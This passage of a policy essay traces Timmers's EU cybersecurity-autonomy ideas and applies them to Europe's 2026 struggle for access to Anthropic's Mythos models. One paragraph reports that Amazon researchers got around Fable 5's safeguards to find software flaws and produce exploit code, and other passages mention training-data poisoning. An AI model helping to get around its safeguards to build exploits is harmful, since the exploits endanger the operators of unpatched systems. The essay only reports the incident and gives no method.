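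The EU's powers can grow, however. In *The European Union's Cybersecurity Industrial Policy*, Timmers notes that over sixty years the EU's mandate spread from economic cooperation to justice and international affairs. With 5G, for example, member states found the technology too complex to judge alone, so they let the Commission bring them together and recommend a "toolbox" of security measures. The toolbox combined a technical assessment with a political assessment of the government behind each supplier. Timmers and Dezeure find it remarkable that governments gave the Commission this role in a matter of national security.

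The EU provided a common method, but the result was less unified because each country could still draw up its own plan and keep buying from Huawei. More of them excluded the company later, under continued American pressure and after the United States had imposed sanctions on firms that supplied Huawei with technology. Since much of the pressure came from Washington, the case is a weak example of European autonomy.

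In his 2020 slides, Timmers proposes adding a clause to the treaty. Under it, the EU would strengthen its own sovereignty where this respects or enhances that of its members and serves common EU interests or Europe's position in the world. Timmers and Dezeure point out that the existing treaties use the word "sovereign" only for British military bases in Cyprus. The clause would give the EU a purpose it lacks, but every member state would have to ratify it, including those most protective of their control over national security. The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether a measure "respects" national sovereignty.

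Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees with Timmers that Europe needs autonomy in cybersecurity if it wants wider digital autonomy. But in *Cyber Security and European Strategic Autonomy*, he argues that the split of responsibility between member states and EU institutions prevents a coherent strategy. Europe also lacks technology of its own, and the internet is dividing into rival spheres. In his view, Europe must therefore either deepen its ties with the United States or commit to an expensive technology and industrial policy.

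Timmers's partnership option seems to avoid this choice only as long as the partners are unspecified. The experts in the 2024 study agreed on reducing dependence on China but disagreed about whether to do the same with the United States. Timmers and colleagues accommodated both views by recommending "politically-accepted" partnerships, which leaves politicians to answer Martin's question.

Governments could make this choice differently for different technologies. The Netherlands is strong in high-end cryptography, for example, so it could support its own industry there and still buy American cloud services. This makes the choice easier, but governments still face it for technologies where Europe has little to build on. The EU's record is mixed. Timmers and Dezeure cite Airbus, the Ariane rockets and the Copernicus satellites as projects that had a clear goal and a sustained budget. Galileo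 also belongs on the list, but it became fully operational more than ten years late, after a plan for private investors to pay two-thirds of the deployment costs collapsed.

### Who used the paper

Timmers himself made the clearest use of the paper in official advice, in a January 2021 study with Dezeure. The Dutch Cyber Security Council, which advises the government, commissioned the study. Timmers and Dezeure cite the 2019 paper for the definition of strategic autonomy and set out its three approaches, adding interdependence to partnerships. They also add a test, not found in the paper, that officials can use to judge whether a case threatens strategic autonomy, and try it on 5G, electronic identity and the foreign takeover of an essential company.

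The Council published its advice in May 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch must up level of home-grown cyber security* (2021) reported the advice that the government must support the national cybersecurity industry or risk depending too much on American and Chinese companies. Within a week, two members of parliament asked the government about it. In its reply, in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2021), the government accepted that some dependencies were undesirable but warned against protectionism and fragmentation. It considered digital autonomy a means and not an end in itself. It also admitted that it kept no full record of how far vital services depended on foreign suppliers, and said that keeping one would be unrealistic with so many suppliers.

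The paper is therefore connected to a parliamentary debate through the study, but this connection shows attention more than influence. The government's phrase "a means and not an end" sounds like Timmers, but the government was speaking of protecting public interests and did not mention him. Some of the measures it listed were older than the study. For instance, it had announced extra protection for telecoms in July 2019, which led to a rule that operators may use only trusted suppliers in critical parts of their networks.

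The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone may use, inspect and change, also criticised the study. Its *Dutch Digital Autonomy must be based on Free Software and Open Standards* (2021) complains that free software and open standards are not central to the proposed solutions. FSFE has an obvious interest in the matter, but the complaint is fair because Timmers had strongly promoted open source as a global common good. In 2024 he and his colleagues recommended that the Netherlands lead an open-source cybersecurity initiative.

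Other writers seem to have found the paper through the Dutch study. A later paper by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, quotes the definition and credits it to Timmers's 2019 paper, but replaces "their institutions" with "democracy". HCSS probably copied the reference from Timmers and Dezeure, who made the same substitution in their own footnote and got the publisher's name slightly wrong in the same way.

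Timmers cited the paper for the definition in his October 2019 commentary, but the definition did not become standard. In April 2021 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, examined how others had used "digital strategic autonomy" and "digital sovereignty" and then proposed its own definition in *Cybersecurity Research Directions for the EU's Digital Strategic Autonomy*. The 2024 study by Timmers and colleagues keeps his idea of deciding and acting on one's own future and lists the 2021 Dutch study among early work on the subject, but it does not cite the 2019 paper.

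### Policy that moved the same way

EU policy has moved in Timmers's direction since 2019. In March 2021 the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, adopted conclusions on cybersecurity that made strategic autonomy in an open economy a key objective. This resembles his combination of partnerships and interdependence. But "open strategic autonomy" was already a popular phrase in Brussels when he adopted it, so the resemblance doesn't show that his paper influenced the Council.

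Timmers probably borrowed from the EU in one case, when he later added "democracy" to his definition, matching the wording of the EU's 2017 cybersecurity strategy. As a former Commission official, he could be expected to use similar language. Juncker's speech and the French defence review also came before the paper. The pandemic and the dispute over Huawei would have pushed governments towards autonomy even without the paper.

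The same caution applies to 2026. In June an EU text called for a shift from risk mitigation to technological sovereignty. Five years earlier, Timmers and Dezeure had written that most EU cybersecurity measures still came from a risk-management perspective and that this was no longer considered sufficient. They were reporting a change of mood already under way, and they wanted to keep risk management and combine it with the other approaches.

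In July 2026 the EU Institute for Security Studies, one of the institutes behind EU Cyber Direct when the paper came out, counted 199 digital initiatives. Timmers has complained more that initiatives don't fit together than that there are too few. In 2021 he and Dezeure found that EU policy was incoherent and therefore weaker in the contest with other powers. The experts interviewed for the 2024 study did not object to the EU's individual cybersecurity laws, but they found the laws so complex in combination that companies were using management time and technical staff to work out the rules.

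## What the options mean for artificial intelligence

In October 2019 Timmers applied his options of risk management, partnerships and the global common good to AI in his commentary on the ethics of AI and cybersecurity. He had in mind AI that monitors networks, runs infrastructure or attacks other software. Models that can search a program for weaknesses with little human help came later. In 2026 Europe's efforts to get access to one family of these models, Anthropic's Mythos, tested his options in practice.

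### The 2019 commentary

Under risk management, AI helps mainly with detection. Sensors in a power grid or a cloud service produce billions of readings, far more than people can check. AI can sift them quickly, so an emergency response team has to look at only a handful of suspicious events. Timmers considered AI essential for this work.

Timmers also thought AI could be intrusive, even coercive, because software that looks for unusual behaviour has to watch everyone's ordinary behaviour too. Deep-learning systems, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, could not explain their decisions, and he feared that operators would follow them blindly or shift responsibility onto "the system". Attackers could corrupt the data such a system learns from, or use their own AI to keep a kill switch hidden. Inspecting code, as Britain did with Huawei, would therefore not be enough for AI. Inspectors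 would also have to check how the data is collected, stored and transmitted.

Automated defence raises a harder problem. Suppose an attack is spreading through an electricity grid and the defensive software can stop it by cutting off one district. Someone there may depend on a ventilator, so the software has in effect chosen whom to put at risk. Laws such as the NIS Directive assume that people make these decisions, but AI works in microseconds, too fast for people to decide. Timmers wanted legislators to rethink the rules for cases where the human is already "out of the loop", but he didn't say what the new rules should be. Officials could, for example, keep the choice political by deciding in advance which districts the software may cut off and who answers for the result.

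For partnerships, Timmers distinguished three roles for AI in security. AI can protect critical infrastructure such as telecoms networks. It can run a system and need protection itself, like the algorithms that steer self-driving cars. It can also be a weapon, either purely digital or combined with physical arms. In the first two cases, he expected like-minded partners to need shared ethics as well as shared security interests. An expert group had just given the Commission ethics guidelines for AI, and he thought a country's willingness to follow them would become part of the debate about whom to trust.

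This led him to what he called "strategic ethics", the use of ethical rules as an instrument of trade policy. His precedent was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which Europeans see as protecting a human right but some other governments see as a trade barrier. Timmers warned that the EU's AI rules would meet the same suspicion and wanted an open debate about how far that suspicion was justified. He advised seeking international acceptance for the guidelines, which would keep the common-good option open. Ethical rules give the EU bargaining power only if suppliers want access to its market enough to accept the rules.

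Under the common-good option, Timmers extended his case for open-source software and distributed security to AI, and recommended that the EU favour these approaches in its research and investment. He also hoped that AI would help correct flaws in the internet's original design, which lacked built-in security and privacy.

In April 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Timmers judged that AI was not ready for a technology alliance because the EU still lacked political awareness and technological focus. In his scores from the same year, however, he gave AI its lowest mark for industry. Weak industry now looks like the better explanation, since politicians give AI plenty of attention but Europe has few companies at the frontier. By 2025, in EuroStack, he was calling for European components in AI too.

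### Who had access to Mythos

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company did not release the model to the public because it was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Anthropic shared it with about 50 partners under its Project Glasswing programme, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The partners included large technology, cybersecurity and financial firms.

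The EU sought access to Mythos from the start but for a long time did not get it, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU agency ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, its rival OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own, IAPP reported. Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to join Glasswing. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

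On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

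The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, though it has an obvious interest in playing the incident down. Even if the government was right about the danger, Europeans lost access over a dispute in which they had no part.

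Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA did not. It is unclear whether ENISA had started using any version by then.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the export controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over the other Glasswing partners, so lifting the controls did not by itself give European defenders the model. Using a second American supplier might not have protected them either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,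 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

ENISA received Mythos 5 around the beginning of September, for defensive use only. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and the Commission confirmed that ENISA did not have it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. tbreak reported that Anthropic had released 5.1 only to US organisations. ENISA was also able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

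Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Security and life-science organisations can apply for it through verification programmes, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access for American government security teams through a cloud service reserved for them. It is not clear whether ENISA has 5.2. The application route may prove more open than the earlier invitations, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and the US government has shown that it can overrule Anthropic.

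### Resilience

Europe's responses correspond roughly to Timmers's options. In 2019 he was writing about AI that protects or attacks systems, and he did not draw these parallels himself. He came closest to the Mythos case in warning that states lose authority when they are "de facto subordinate to powerful global providers".

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, relies heavily on risk management. The Commission wants operators of critical infrastructure to install security fixes faster and to use the AI models already available to them. ENISA is to match important open-source projects with sponsors who can provide staff or AI tools. The Commission also plans a competition to develop AI that helps repair flaws, because AI now finds them faster than people can fix them. These measures would help against an attacker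 using any model, and most do not depend on access to Mythos.

The Commission also wants contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access to a model. This approach treats dependence on the model as a risk to manage. The measures are useful only if Europe can switch to another model, either its own or one that nobody can withdraw.

The Commission is more confident in the law than Timmers was. It considers the existing rules, including NIS2 (the successor to the NIS Directive), robust to new technology if governments implement them properly. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for digital policy, told the European Parliament that advanced models can build tools for an attack "in minutes or hours". That speed makes Timmers's question about laws written for human decision-makers more pressing than it was in 2019. Installing fixes sooner reduces the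 number of successful attacks, but leaves open who may authorise an automatic response to an attack already under way.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, wrote that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. This is too harsh about resilience, since the plan builds on binding laws, but it is fairer about access.

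### Negotiated access

The Commission's main proposal on access is a "European Blueprint", due by the end of 2026. It would set out which European organisations should get models with advanced cyber capabilities and under what security conditions, but companies would not have to follow it. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also preparing a secure platform for testing such models. Participants must pay their own costs and bring their own access keys, so an electricity company that Anthropic has turned down could not use the platform to try Mythos.

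Negotiated access gives Europe no share of control, although it looks like the partnership option. ENISA can test Mythos 5 but has no say over which version it gets or how long its access lasts. The Commission's plans to work with the G7 and other like-minded countries on evaluating models are closer to a partnership, but they concern the models' safety, not who controls them.

The case also shows the limits of strategic ethics. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against the companies behind the most advanced models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or require a company to withdraw the model from the European market. These powers help the EU keep out a dangerous model but do little to make a company supply a useful one to European defenders. Threatening to ban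 Mythos would have made little sense as a way to get access to it.

Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to have their models evaluated by the UK AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power. The AI Act may therefore have made the EU a less attractive partner. But lighter regulation doesn't guarantee access. The British institute was among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos but, according to an insider cited by Techzine, did not receive 5.1.

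Timmers's other tool for dealing with foreign powers is strategic interdependence. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that Europe lacks the leverage for it because retaliation would mostly hurt Europe itself. This is somewhat overstated, since the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips, including those that American AI companies use. But withholding the machines would be a drastic response to a delayed security model, and Europe needs the chips too. Such interdependence might deter a complete and lasting cut-off of Europe's access to models, but it is poorly suited to bargaining over a three-month delay.

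### A European model

The Action Plan says Europe must develop its own frontier AI, meaning models close to the most capable in the world. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would support this by expanding European data centres and giving frontier projects priority for the EU's computing resources. The Commission has also chosen a consortium called EUROPA to build an advanced open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, using European supercomputers.

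EuroStack's €300 billion could not pay for both a leading AI model and the rest of the plan, unless the Commission's estimate for frontier AI is much too high. The Commission expects frontier AI to require hundreds of billions of euros. It says public funds can cover only part of this, so most of the money would presumably be private.

Europe also faces constraints other than money. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, told the chamber that Europe depends on others mainly for the infrastructure behind the models. Sevenard and Cook point to expensive electricity, slow permits and salaries too low to keep the best researchers. They doubt that a divided EU will fix these problems in time, and Ciaran Martin raises a similar objection.

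But Sevenard and Cook want Europe to have enough capability to keep industry, defence and research running if someone switches off a foreign model, not to overtake the United States. They see negotiated access as a supplement to this capability. This goal is more realistic, and it fits Timmers's distinction between having one's own capabilities and going it alone. A European model that was a year behind could still check hospital software for known kinds of flaws during a cut-off. It would miss some flaws that an attacker with a newer model could find, so Europe would still have reason to negotiate for access to the best models.

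### Open-weight models

Companies that release open-weight models publish the numerical parameters the models learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can download a copy and run it, and no government can switch that copy off from abroad. Such models come closest to the open-source AI that Timmers wanted to promote as a global common good, although he did not discuss open weights in 2019.

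Open-weight models are already useful for cybersecurity. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of such models, was among those that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon incident. Open-weight models still trail the most advanced closed models, although the Commission sees the gap narrowing. Mythos 5 was released in June, so if the gap is about half a year, an open-weight equivalent would appear around the end of 2026. On that assumption, negotiation was faster, because ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months after its release, but only that one agency benefited. Any hospital or power company in Europe with the necessary hardware and staff can use an open-weight model without asking permission once it is released.

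Attackers can download the same model. In the Action Plan, the Commission expects criminals to gain advanced capabilities this way as open models improve. Defenders with early access can therefore also use the time before open models catch up to repair flaws. This makes negotiated access more valuable if ENISA can share its findings, but much less so if its work remains a test.

Open weights also lack the shared governance that Timmers wanted for a common good. The company that trains an open-weight model decides whether to publish the next one, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Open-weight developers often keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot rule out the data poisoning Timmers warned about in 2019.

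A European agency that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send its data to China and can keep using the model if relations worsen. But it still has to decide how far to trust a system whose training it could not observe, much as governments did with Huawei's equipment. The EUROPA model could be an alternative with a European developer and open code, if it becomes good enough for security work. It would combine Europe's own capabilities with the common good, in line with Timmers's 2019 advice to spend public research money on open-source AI.
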